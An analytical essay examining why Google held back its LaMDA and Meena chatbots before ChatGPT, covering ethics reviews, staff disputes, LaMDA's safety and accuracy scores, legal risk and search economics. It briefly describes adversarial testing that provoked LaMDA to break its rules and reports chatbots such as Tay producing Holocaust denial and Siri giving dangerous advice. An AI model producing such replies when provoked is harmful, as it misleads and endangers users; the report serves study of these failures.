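VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews of AI* quotes a Google executive who said, six months after the Principles appeared, that most cases had been in line with them. But according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, reviewers in its cloud-computing business rejected a product for judging creditworthiness because it might treat people differently by race or gender. They made that decision in 2019 and confirmed it in 2020. Banks would presumably have paid for such a product, so the reviews could evidently block a business opportunity, although a biased lending tool would also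 have invited lawsuits.

In 2021 the council considered large language models as a group and ruled that cautious research could continue, but that Google should launch no such model without a full review. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that LaMDA had gone through eleven reviews by then, and that the council had completed two reviews of it that year. The council chose to put testing and guardrails "above speeding the technology to market". Google did not say how many of the eleven reviews ended in refusal, and at least some of those reviews concerned a small public trial that Google approved.

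The Principles contain no figures for how safe a chatbot must be, and they could have been used to justify either releasing Meena or withholding it. A strict reading of the principle on unfair bias would rule out every large language model, since all of them learn biases from their training text. But another principle recommends "testing in constrained environments", which fairly describes the limited release that Meena's team had wanted.

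Because the rules are this open, the outcome depends on who applies them. The council included business executives, and Google describes the council's work as weighing ethical risks against possible business opportunities. A refusal under the Principles could therefore have a commercial motive, but the refusal itself is not evidence of one.

The reviewers of Google's image generators also imposed limits that fear of embarrassment doesn't explain well. At first they stopped the models from drawing people at all, even in tests inside the company. This disappointed staff, especially because rival models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and checked that existing software could recognise them, which allowed Google to relax the rule and block only photorealistic faces. Outsiders would not have seen pictures from the internal tests unless somebody leaked them,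 so the reviewers probably did worry about the harms they named.

### The disputes over Timnit Gebru and Blake Lemoine

Two disputes with employees made any release of LaMDA more sensitive. One was with Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher who said in late 2020 that Google had fired her. By her account, she had refused to retract a paper on the risks of large language models and had then complained about the matter in an email to colleagues. Google said that it had not fired her and that the research was not rigorous enough. Google's LaMDA researchers later cited the published paper among earlier work on bias in language models. The citation is in some tension with Google's criticism, although researchers also cite work they disagree with.

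Google's leaders had apparently refused to release Meena before this dispute, so the dispute cannot have originally caused their caution. But it changed how Google managed such research. Google wrote that after "a prominent researcher left" it revised how it reviewed research papers and appointed specialists to examine sensitive employee departures. It also brought dozens of responsible AI teams into one organisation. In May 2021 the company promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, and Pichai demonstrated LaMDA a week later.

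The council's rule on language models dates from the same year, though Google did not connect it with Gebru. After her departure, a harmful reply from a public LaMDA would have looked like proof of a warning that Google had tried to suppress, so the company had more reason both to avoid harm and to fear embarrassment.

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that he believed LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own, and published conversations with it. Google fired him that summer, saying that his concerns lacked merit and that he had broken its employment and data-security policies. Pichai said in September that LaMDA was "not sentient by any stretch of the imagination", as Robison reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant proves that A.I. isn’t sentient* (2022). Lemoine later explained that he had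 published the conversations because he feared the public did not know how advanced AI was becoming, according to Bove's *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient* (2023). By then he also thought releasing such chatbots was dangerous.

Lemoine told the *Journal* that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but dropped the idea after his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. The *Journal* names no other source for this account, in which Lemoine himself is the cause. The account may still be partly right, because Google announced a much more limited LaMDA app at that conference and may have reduced a larger plan instead of abandoning it.

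The affair also strengthened Google's safety argument. In January 2022, Thoppilan and colleagues had warned that people might attribute a personality to a chatbot even when they knew it was artificial, and that somebody could exploit this to manipulate them. A few months later, one of Google's own engineers came to believe that the chatbot had feelings. Members of the public, who knew less about how it worked, could plausibly make the same mistake. Google listed this tendency among its concerns about LaMDA that year, alongside fairness and factual accuracy.

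### What Google measured

Readers can check the official reason against data in the LaMDA paper. Thoppilan and colleagues measured quality, safety and groundedness, which is whether known sources support what the chatbot says.

Five raters judged the quality of each reply by whether it was sensible, specific and interesting, and a reply passed each test if at least three of them said yes. The researchers needed all three tests because dull answers can score well for sensibleness. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" gets 70%.

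To train and test LaMDA for safety, testers held about 8,000 conversations with it. Some were ordinary, some touched on sensitive topics, and in others the testers tried to make LaMDA break its rules. The researchers kept some of these attempts out of the training data and used them for the final test, so the safety score measures LaMDA's responses to 1,458 deliberate provocations. A reply passed if, for each rule, at least two of three raters found no violation.

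To measure groundedness, raters checked whether an authoritative source supported each reply that made claims about the outside world. A related score, informativeness, is the number of supported replies as a share of all replies, including those that make no factual claim.

The team then improved LaMDA by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. LaMDA learned to predict the raters' judgements and used these predictions to filter and rank its draft replies. It also learned to check facts with a search tool. In one example, LaMDA drafted a reply claiming that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had helped inspire the painter Joan Miró. This was almost certainly false, because Miró's career was largely over before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions. LaMDA searched for the two names together, found no support for the claim and replaced it with a remark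 about Gascoigne's interest in Japanese flower arrangement.

The table gives the results for the largest version. The comparison in the last column uses replies that paid workers wrote to a sample of the same test conversations.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 80.2% | 92.3% | Close |
| Specificity | 49.8% | 79.0% | Close |
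| Interestingness | 15.8% | 25.7% | Better, but the workers had little incentive to be interesting |
| Safety | 88.0% | 95.2% | Well below |
| Groundedness | 57.9% | 73.2% | Well below people with a search tool |
| Informativeness | 41.3% | 62.3% | Better than people without a search tool, well below people with one |

After fine-tuning, LaMDA broke its safety rules in response to 4.8% of provocations, down from 12%. Most users do not try to provoke a chatbot, and the rules covered swearing and political opinions as well as dangerous advice, so seriously harmful replies would have been much rarer in ordinary use. But if a million people had each sent ten messages a day, and one message in a hundred had been a provocation, LaMDA would have given about 4,800 rule-breaking replies a day at that rate. Google Assistant had 500 million monthly users. The researchers also warned that most of their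 testers had found common problems and missed rare ones, which might be more serious.

LaMDA's record on facts was worse. More than a quarter of its replies that made factual claims lacked support from known sources. Unsupported claims can be true, but LaMDA also made absurd mistakes. It correctly said that cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the moon, then added that he had brought back moon rocks. When a user asked how many apples would remain if someone with 184,624 gave away 18,371, it answered six.

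These results support Google's claim that LaMDA was not ready to answer questions for hundreds of millions of people. Thoppilan and colleagues described LaMDA as a recipe for making chatbots and said it might eventually lead to finished versions for particular uses.

But the results suggest that Google could have reduced the faults fairly quickly. The human-labelled examples amounted to less than 0.001% of the original training data. After fine-tuning on them, even the smallest version, about one-seventieth the size of the largest, scored 93.8% for safety. More examples evidently helped more than a bigger model did, and the researchers expected further significant gains. They also said that collecting such examples was slow and expensive, and that fine-tuning might not remove rare failures. The expense alone would hardly have stopped Google, which was among the richest companies in the world.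 Google later said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, but Fox Business gives no figures.

Google also never said publicly what safety score would have been good enough. A score of 95.2% did not lead to a general release, and outsiders cannot tell whether 98% would have. Google had not published any safety score when it refused the trial of Meena. It may have had internal results, but outsiders cannot judge from the published ones whether that first refusal was justified.

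### What Google allowed people to try

The conference app, AI Test Kitchen, offered its first users three tasks in August 2022. They could name a place for LaMDA to describe, name a goal for it to break into steps, or chat with it about dogs. If a user changed the subject during the dog chat, LaMDA was supposed to steer the conversation back.

Google's limits on subject matter are better evidence of its worries than its limits on user numbers. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told O'Brien in November 2022 that it would be irresponsible to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls". This was about four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so he was not making excuses for losing to it. But Google had already prevented mass production by admitting few users. Restricting conversations to dogs reduced the chance that any one user would receive an offensive or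 false reply.

Keeping the chatbot on one subject also had a research purpose. It made the chatbot easier to control and let Google learn how often users managed to divert it. A careful company might well begin with such a test, but this was still the most Google would offer the public 15 months after announcing LaMDA.

Google was less strict with people it had chosen. The writers it invited to try its writing assistant, including Robin Sloan, could ask about anything from magical rabbits to Venice in 1700. Google acknowledged in its paper on the trial that the assistant wrote clichés and showed some gender bias. Google could tolerate known faults when a few invited professionals used the system. About two years earlier, it had refused to let Meena's team give outside researchers similar access, although those researchers would have understood the faults at least as well as novelists did.

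### Pichai's explanation in 2026

Pichai gave his account in an interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, which PPC Land dates to 7 April 2026. He said Google had already conceived a product like ChatGPT, in the form of LaMDA, but that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and Google could not possibly have released it at that time. He added that years of measuring the quality of search results had perhaps raised the company's bar for what was acceptable.

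He also gave a technical reason for limiting AI Test Kitchen. Google did not have a complete version of LaMDA trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The LaMDA team had used human judgements mainly to filter the model's drafts and to choose examples for further training. A filter can block toxic drafts, but the model may keep producing them, and some will get through.

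The published figures partly support Pichai. Before fine-tuning, LaMDA gave unsafe replies to provocations two and a half times as often as afterwards, so an unfiltered version could well have struck him as much more toxic. But the safer version existed by January 2022, and his description of the one he saw does not explain why Google withheld the safer one. The missing training method was also publicly known. Anthropic published its version in April 2022, and DeepMind used the method for Sparrow the same year. Google could have used it on LaMDA sooner if releasing a chatbot had been urgent.

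Pichai said that OpenAI had been lucky to see how quickly its models were improving at writing computer code, and that this may have been "a signal we were missing". This comes close to admitting that Google misjudged the technology's value. It is more credible than the rest of his account because it is less flattering to him than citing toxicity and high standards, which make the delay sound responsible. If he is right, LaMDA stayed unready partly because Google's leaders did not think it was worth hurrying.

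His memory may have changed since then, and by 2026 he was defending a decision that had looked like a famous mistake. His reference to search standards is plausible, but it also shows that "ready" meant something different at Google than at a company without a search engine.

### Character.AI and ChatGPT

De Freitas and Shazeer showed that a small company could release a chatbot of this kind. Their company, Character Technologies, launched Character.AI in 2022, about a year after they left Google. It let users create and talk to chatbots that played characters such as Socrates. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in March 2023.

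People forgive more errors in role-play than in search, because they expect a fictional character to make things up. But Google could have offered role-play too. Thoppilan and colleagues tested a version of LaMDA that taught people about Mount Everest while pretending to be the mountain. It stayed in character in 91% of its replies, and users found 65% of them helpful, compared with 18% before fine-tuning. It still gave facts without known support in about 30% of its replies, which would be a serious defect in a search engine but perhaps a tolerable one in a role-play chatbot that carried a warning.

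Character.AI's popularity did not prove that it was safe. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his death. The LaMDA researchers had acknowledged that their safety score did not capture slow harms, such as a user becoming dependent on a chatbot. On this point, Google's caution looks more justified in hindsight than its safety measurements alone would suggest.

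ChatGPT also succeeded despite obvious faults. It stated falsehoods confidently and, as Bove notes, soon became notorious for helping students cheat and for showing racial and gender bias. At its launch it could not look anything up on the internet, whereas LaMDA could check its claims with a search tool. Lemoine said in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that LaMDA "would smoke ChatGPT". He had an unusually high regard for LaMDA, and without a test of both on the same questions, his claim is only an opinion. ChatGPT's training may well have made it less toxic, so the two probably differed more in offensiveness than in factual errors.

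Google's executives could not have known in 2021 that millions of people would put up with such errors. If they expected users to reject an unreliable chatbot, ChatGPT's success showed they were wrong, but they may still have been right to worry about harm. LaMDA's faults alone would probably have kept it out of Google Assistant that year. But such faults don't explain why Google would not let a few dozen outside researchers try Meena, or why it limited the public to a conversation about dogs.

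## Did fear of embarrassment or lawsuits stop Google?

Fear of embarrassment probably stopped Google from offering even small trials of its early chatbots. Google's head of AI cited reputational risk in December 2022, one of the engineers behind LaMDA later said much the same, and a Google founder has come close to saying so. The evidence that fear of lawsuits stopped Google is much weaker. Some employees worried about liability, but none of the insiders quoted on these decisions describes lawyers stopping a release before ChatGPT.

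### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. It imitated the slang of a 19-year-old American and learned from the people who wrote to it. Some of them tried to teach it racist and sexist messages. The easiest way was to have Tay repeat a sentence, and Metz and Collins, in *To give AI the gift of gab*, blame most of the trouble on the design flaw that allowed this. But Tay also gave offensive replies that nobody had dictated, such as saying the Holocaust was made up when somebody asked whether it had happened.

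Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, after it sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. It had some reason to be surprised, because its similar chatbot in China had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident.

Other companies treated Tay as a warning for years. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at Facebook and several universities, named a class of chatbot failure the "Instigator (Tay) effect". Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) listed Tay among the industry's high-profile missteps seven years later. Companies got another warning in November 2022, when Meta, Facebook's parent company, withdrew Galactica,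 a tool for summarising scientific research, after three days of criticism over inaccurate and biased summaries.

Users could not have taught LaMDA slurs as they taught Tay, because Google finished training the model before they talked to it. But they could still have provoked it. Dinan and colleagues noted that newer kinds of chatbots remained vulnerable to messages written to draw out abuse, even when developers had removed offensive text from the training data.

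Tay alone does not explain Google's caution, since Microsoft, the company it embarrassed, drew a different lesson. Microsoft released a successor, Zo, before the end of 2016. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said in February 2023 that Tay had taught the company to get serious about safety and ethics, not to never try again. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) suggests that this experience prepared Microsoft to work with OpenAI. Scott was speaking in the week Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, when his account made the company look good, but Microsoft had by then invested at least $3 billion in OpenAI, which is consistent with what he said.

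These risks did not stop Meta either. In August 2022 Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot and kept it online after it made racist comments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the public had found BlenderBot boring because Meta had made it safe. So a large, well-known company could release a chatbot before ChatGPT and survive the bad publicity.

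### What Google's insiders said about reputation

Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google employees asked executives at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for some time. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was therefore moving "more conservatively". He and Pichai said a mistake would hurt Google more because people have to trust its answers. CNBC reported on the meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* reproduces much of CNBC's account.

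Dean also said that factual accuracy was very important for anything like search, that bias and toxicity mattered for other uses, and that the technology was not good enough for a broad release. So he cited ordinary harm and readiness as well as reputation. But only reputation distinguished Google from OpenAI, whose chatbot had the same kinds of fault. Dean did not claim that a false answer from Google would harm users more than the same answer from ChatGPT. It might, since people tend to believe Google, but he and Pichai presented the difference as a risk to the company.

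The remarks are fairly good evidence of what Google's leaders thought that month. An executive who wanted only to sound responsible would have talked about users and not mentioned the brand. The remarks are weaker evidence of why Google refused to release Meena some two years earlier, because Dean was explaining why the company had not yet released a competitor to ChatGPT.

Noam Shazeer's account concerns the earlier period. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), Shazeer, by then running Character Technologies, told an interviewer that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He was thinking of entertainment, and said in the same interview that a company offering an AI doctor had to be very careful about false information, whereas an AI friend is supposed to make things up. By his account, Google withheld a product whose mistakes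 would have done users little harm. But he had a rival company to promote, and the later lawsuit over a boy's death suggests he underestimated the harm.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience at Stanford University in December 2025 that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (transcript in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin 2025). "Dumb" describes an embarrassing reply better than a dangerous one. But Brin put another failing first, saying that Google had not taken the Transformer seriously enough and had invested too little in computing power to build on it, so fear may have been only part of the reason even in his view.

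Lower-ranking employees said something similar. The *Washington Post* interviewed six current and former staff of Google and Meta. According to its report, carried by the Inquirer, some of the frustration inside Google came from a sense that the company never turned its best technology into products because it feared bad publicity, for instance over a biased model. At Meta, public relations staff reviewed some projects before launch.

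Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, gave a different emphasis when he testified in October 2023 in the US government's competition case against Google. He said it had not yet been "responsible" to put the technology in front of users, because of concerns about factual accuracy and toxicity. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that Google attributed the delay to concern about harm to society. The company had a strong interest in that explanation, since the government was arguing that it had held back to protect its search monopoly. Raghavan named the same faults as Dean, and both men may have been describing the same worry in different ways.

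### Why the same mistake costs a large company more

A company that cares only about money should launch a product if the expected gain is larger than the chance of a scandal times the loss it would cause. That loss depends on the brand's value and the share of it a scandal would destroy. The table applies this rule to a start-up and a large company that could each launch the same chatbot. All its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real companies.

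| Illustrative figures | Start-up | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the brand at stake | $1 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Share of that value lost in a scandal | 50% | 2% |
| Loss if there is a scandal | $500 million | $20 billion |
| Chance of a scandal | 10% | 10% |
| Expected loss | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Expected gain from launching | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Expected result | $450 million gain | $1 billion loss |

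In this example, the large company would earn twice as much from the chatbot as the start-up and lose a far smaller share of its value in a scandal. It still does better by not launching unless it can bring the chance of a scandal below 5%. The start-up should launch even if a scandal is very likely, because it has little to lose.

The same arithmetic can explain why a company would refuse to allow a small trial. Suppose the large company would get $10 million worth of useful feedback from letting 50 outside researchers use the chatbot, but there is a one-in-200 chance that one of them publishes something that causes a scandal. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company should refuse, even though the trial would almost certainly go well. This kind of fear could explain why Google refused to let researchers try Meena.

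A rival's launch can change the large company's best choice even if its own chatbot stays the same. If staying out of the market would now cost the company $5 billion in lost business, it does better to launch at an expected loss of $1 billion.

The least certain number is the share of a company's value that a scandal destroys. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in promotional material, according to Mollman. That was roughly 8% of what the company had been worth two months earlier. But investors were also reacting to signs that Microsoft was pulling ahead, so the error did not cause the whole fall. Tay did Microsoft no obvious lasting damage, which suggests a smaller loss. Google's executives may well have overestimated the danger, but their fear could still have been the real reason for their decision.

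The example also assumes that the large company expects only a modest gain. Google could have offered a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people at once, so its gain might have been far larger than a start-up's. But Timnit Gebru, a former Google ethics researcher, told the *Post* that Google had lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation, and that after ChatGPT it might see a threat to its main business and take the risk. If she is right, brand risk held Google back only because the company saw so little to gain, and a chatbot's possible effect on advertising would have made that gain look even smaller.

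### Could people have sued over a chatbot's answers?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a search result links to a page that defames someone, the victim can sue whoever wrote the page but generally cannot sue Google.

The law probably does not protect a chatbot's answers in the same way. Section 230 does not cover content that the service helped to create, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. A company can argue that the sentences derive from other people's writing in the training data, but those people did not choose the chatbot's words. Google would have risked losing one of its best legal defences by moving from links to answers.

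The Inquirer reports that Google employees thought giving a single answer could increase the company's liability if the answer proved harmful or plagiarised. One former researcher said the company did not want the responsibility of providing single answers. This is the most direct evidence that legal exposure influenced Google's thinking about chatbots and search, although it comes from people who built the technology, not from the lawyers.

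The courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers text written by AI. During a Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect such text. The court decided the case that May without interpreting Section 230.

The first prominent defamation ruling favoured the AI company for other reasons. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 that a reasonable reader who had seen OpenAI's warnings would not have taken the statement as fact, and that Walters had shown neither fault nor damage. That reasoning helps a company that warns its users, but it might help Google less because its executives said that people need to trust its answers.

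In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in the suit over the death of the 14-year-old Character.AI user. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution. She also let claims against Google proceed, partly because of Google's links to the technology and its developers. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Google had to defend itself over a chatbot that its former employees released, even though it had kept its own from the public.

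### Copyright and privacy

Training a language model involves copying huge amounts of text, much of it under copyright. US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Google had unusual reason to rely on this doctrine, because a US court ruled in 2015 that the company's scanning of millions of books was fair use. *Generative AI on Trial, Text-to-Music Pumps Up the Volume, Robotaxis Face Headwinds* mentions that ruling in its account of the first lawsuits over generative AI.

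Google's conduct before 2023 does not suggest that it worried much about copyright in text. In 2018 it released BERT, a free, downloadable model trained partly on thousands of self-published novels that university researchers had collected from a website. Some of the novelists had objected in 2016 to Google's use of their books. Withholding a model also protects the developer only partly, because the developer has already copied the works during training. It mainly makes a lawsuit less likely, because authors cannot test the model.

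With music, legal exposure probably played a part. *MusicLM* (2023), on a Google model that turns written descriptions into music, mentions a risk of misappropriating creative content and says there were no plans to release the model. The researchers had also tested how much of the training music it reproduced. *Noise2Music* (2023), on a similar system, raises the same worry about output that exactly matches the training examples, and also warns of caricaturing musical cultures. Both papers present copying as an ethical matter, but record companies are known for suing. Both papers also came out after ChatGPT, and by May 2023 Google was letting the public try MusicLM, with a block on some requests that named particular artists.

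The lawsuits came after the products became popular. Fortune (2023) reported in July on a lawsuit accusing Google of secretly harvesting personal and creative material from the internet. Google called the suit baseless and said it had been clear for years about training AI on public data.

Lower courts have since divided on copyright. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training of Claude on books was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after the ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown harm to the market for their books, but warned that authors with better evidence would often win. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, while a court in Munich held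 that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised.

Google could not have known any of this when it refused to release Meena, but the rulings give some idea of the amounts involved. Anthropic's settlement equals about one week of Alphabet's profit in 2021. A jury could have awarded far more, because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. A cautious lawyer could reasonably have worried about copyright, but a company of Google's size could have decided to take the risk.

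Privacy law was a more immediate constraint. In 2011 Google settled a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, by accepting 20 years of outside privacy audits, and the following year it paid $22.5 million over a breach of the settlement. Meta made a similar agreement, and its compliance experts checked some projects against it before launch, according to the Inquirer. Training chatbots also created a new way to break privacy rules. In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined the developer of Luda, a chatbot trained on people's private messages without proper consent.

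European regulators delayed chatbots after ChatGPT appeared. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. In June 2023 Google postponed Bard's launch in the European Union after Google's lead privacy regulator there, in Ireland, said it had not received enough information. Bard launched in the European Union in July. This is the clearest case of legal pressure holding back a Google chatbot, and the delay affected one region for a few weeks.

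### Did lawyers block any release before 2023?

Google's lawyers had influence over these decisions, since the team that made initial assessments under the AI Principles included legal specialists, but this doesn't show that they had a veto. Nemade attributed the refusal to release Meena to safety and fairness, while Dean, Shazeer and Brin talked about reputation and mistakes.

Their silence about lawyers is weak evidence, because companies rarely disclose legal advice and the law usually lets them keep it confidential. An executive who held back a product on a lawyer's advice would also have reason to keep quiet, because admitting it could help someone who later sued the company.

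A Google presentation from around the turn of 2023 listed "copyright, privacy and antitrust" as the primary risks of AI technology, according to The Statesman's *Google may introduce ChatGPT competitor in May*. This is probably the presentation that *The New York Times* reviewed in January 2023. Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* notes that the presentation the *Times* reviewed set out plans to unveil more than 20 products that year. If so, Google's managers regarded the legal risks as serious and intended to launch anyway.

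Antitrust law, which limits how dominant companies may behave, may even have given Google a reason to release its chatbot. In the antitrust case against Google, government lawyers argued that the long delay had deprived consumers of a better product. Alba and Nylen note that a similar argument had worked in the case that broke up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s.

On this evidence, Google would probably have withheld Meena and LaMDA as stand-alone chatbots even if it had faced no legal risk. But that risk may have been decisive in keeping LaMDA out of search, where a chatbot's answers would have replaced links that Section 230 protected.

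### Harm that nobody would trace to Google

A company that fears embarrassment will often act like one that cares about its users. Both would stop a chatbot from insulting people or recommending a dangerous dose of medicine, one because it would expect the reply to appear in a newspaper and the other because the reply could hurt someone. Their choices differ when a reply is embarrassing but harmless, such as a swear word or an absurd answer to a simple sum, and when a reply harms someone but nobody connects the harm with the company.

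Dinan and colleagues describe a harm of this second sort, the "Impostor effect", in which a chatbot gives unsafe advice in a dangerous situation. They contrast it with the Tay effect, in which a chatbot produces offensive text. In one example, a participant in a 2018 study told Apple's voice assistant, Siri, that he was taking the opioid painkiller OxyContin and asked how many drinks he could have that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that he could drink until then. The study's researchers judged that the mistake could have killed him. If it had happened at home, his family might never have learned that Siri was involved.

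Tay's offensive tweets made headlines around the world, while Siri remained on sale. A company that learned about chatbots mainly from Tay would therefore focus mostly on preventing offence, even though Dinan and colleagues considered bad advice more likely to cause physical injury.

Google was concerned about more than embarrassment, since it also guarded against some harms that nobody would have traced to it, such as false medical advice and the bulk text that worried Ghahramani. Someone who receives a spam message can rarely tell which model wrote it.

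Google was strictest where a single bad reply could become news, as when it refused a trial of Meena and limited AI Test Kitchen to narrow tasks. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was more clearly meant to protect other people, since victims of any spam the model produced would rarely have known that OpenAI had built it.

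## Was Google protecting its search advertising?

Concern for search advertising probably made Google slower to launch a chatbot, but it was probably not enough on its own to keep LaMDA from the public. A former insider remembers colleagues warning that LaMDA would undermine search, and in economic theory a dominant company has some reason to delay a product that competes with its own. But this motive doesn't explain why Google refused a small trial of Meena, since the trial would have put almost no advertising at risk. It also fits poorly with signs that Google's leaders underrated the technology.

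### How a search earns money

When somebody searches for something they might buy, Google runs an automatic auction among advertisers who want to appear next to the results. An advertiser usually pays only if the user clicks, so Google's revenue from these ads is the number of paid clicks multiplied by the average price of a click. For example, Rijo reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) that paid clicks rose 8% and the average price rose 4% in the third quarter of 2026. Together, those increases account for the 12% growth in search revenue.

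Alphabet's revenue in 2022 was $282.8 billion (Alphabet, 2023). *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) attributes more than $160 billion of that, or about 57%, to search. It also reports that people made 8.5 billion searches a day, so the average search earned about five cents. Google has said that about 80% of searches show no advertisements at the top of the page, so most searches earned nothing and the revenue from a small share paid for the rest.

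A page of results has room for several advertisements, and a user comparing them may click on more than one. A written answer leaves less room, and a user satisfied with it has no reason to click on anything. Google can put advertisements beside the answer or inside it, but Elizabeth Reid, who ran search, told Kahn in 2023 that the company was still experimenting with where to place them.

Writing an answer also costs more than finding links. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search, though he expected the cost to fall quickly. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley put an ordinary search at about a fifth of a cent, so Hennessy's ratio would mean about two cents per exchange. The analysts estimated that answering half of Google's searches with 50 words of generated text would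 add $6 billion a year to its costs, or a little under 0.4 cents per answer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated 0.36 cents for ChatGPT.

At 0.36 cents each, answering every search this way in 2022 would have cost about $11 billion, or 15% of Alphabet's operating profit. At two cents each, it would have cost about $62 billion, most of that profit. The cost in 2021 was probably higher, because LaMDA wrote several drafts for every reply it sent. High running costs are a reason for any company to wait, so they are partly a matter of readiness. But they mattered more to Google than to a start-up, because Google could already answer the same questions for 0.2 cents each.

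Written answers also take visitors away from other websites. Google needs those sites to keep publishing material for it to search, and it sells advertising on many of them. That advertising brought in $8.5 billion in the last quarter of 2022. According to Fox Business, executives said internally that Google had to add generated answers without upsetting website owners, partly by including links to sources. Their concern was reasonable, as the publisher Ziff Davis has lost 37% of its visits from Google, according to Rijo's *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (2026).

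### Why a dominant company might wait

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what a monopolist and a newcomer gain from the same invention. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 billion a year from one product, and a new product would earn $110 billion a year but make the old one worthless. The monopolist gains only $10 billion a year by introducing it, because the new profit replaces the old. A newcomer has no profit to replace, so it gains the full $110 billion. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

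Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist also has to consider what happens if somebody else introduces the product. Suppose the monopolist earns M while it has the market to itself. If a newcomer enters, the monopolist earns I and the newcomer earns E. The monopolist therefore gains M − I by moving first and keeping the newcomer out, while the newcomer gains E by entering. Competition lowers prices, so two rivals usually earn less between them than one monopolist would. When they do, M is larger than I + E, so M − I is larger than E, and the monopolist has more reason to move first than the newcomer has to enter.

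Their argument assumes that moving first keeps the rival out, as a patent can. Google could not have kept OpenAI out by launching LaMDA, because OpenAI already had capable models. The table therefore shows Google's annual profit in an invented example where the rival can enter even if Google launches first.

| Google's choice | No rival launches a chatbot | A rival launches one |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $100 billion, all from search | $60 billion, all from search |
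| Launch | $90 billion ($75 billion from search, $15 billion from the chatbot) | $70 billion ($58 billion from search, $12 billion from the chatbot) |

Google earns $10 billion more by waiting if no rival launches, but $10 billion more by launching if a rival is sure to launch, because many of the users it was trying to keep in search will then leave anyway. It should therefore launch if it thinks the chance of a rival's launch is above 50%.

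The result also depends on how much damage Google expects from the rival. If a rival's chatbot would take only $5 billion from search, waiting would earn Google $95 billion, while launching could never earn more than $90 billion. So a company that withheld a chatbot to protect search must have believed that its own chatbot would draw many people away from search and that no rival was likely to do the same soon. Google's managers could have believed both in 2021, because Google could release a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people in a day and hardly anybody outside the industry had heard of OpenAI.

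### What insiders remembered

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who worked at Google until January 2022, has given the most direct account of fears within Google for its search business. ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* quotes a podcast in which he said that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" of LaMDA. He recalled them saying that it would never be safe, would always make things up and was "going to undermine our search business". The other half, he said, thought it was the future of search.

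Suleyman left Google ten months before ChatGPT appeared, so the arguments he describes took place while Google still thought it could take its time. But he mentioned safety and false answers before search, then returned to safety. He was also summarising many colleagues' views from memory, and he did not say that the sceptics included the executives who made the decision. He had wanted to launch LaMDA himself and was running Microsoft's AI business when he gave this account, so he had some reason to make Google look timid.

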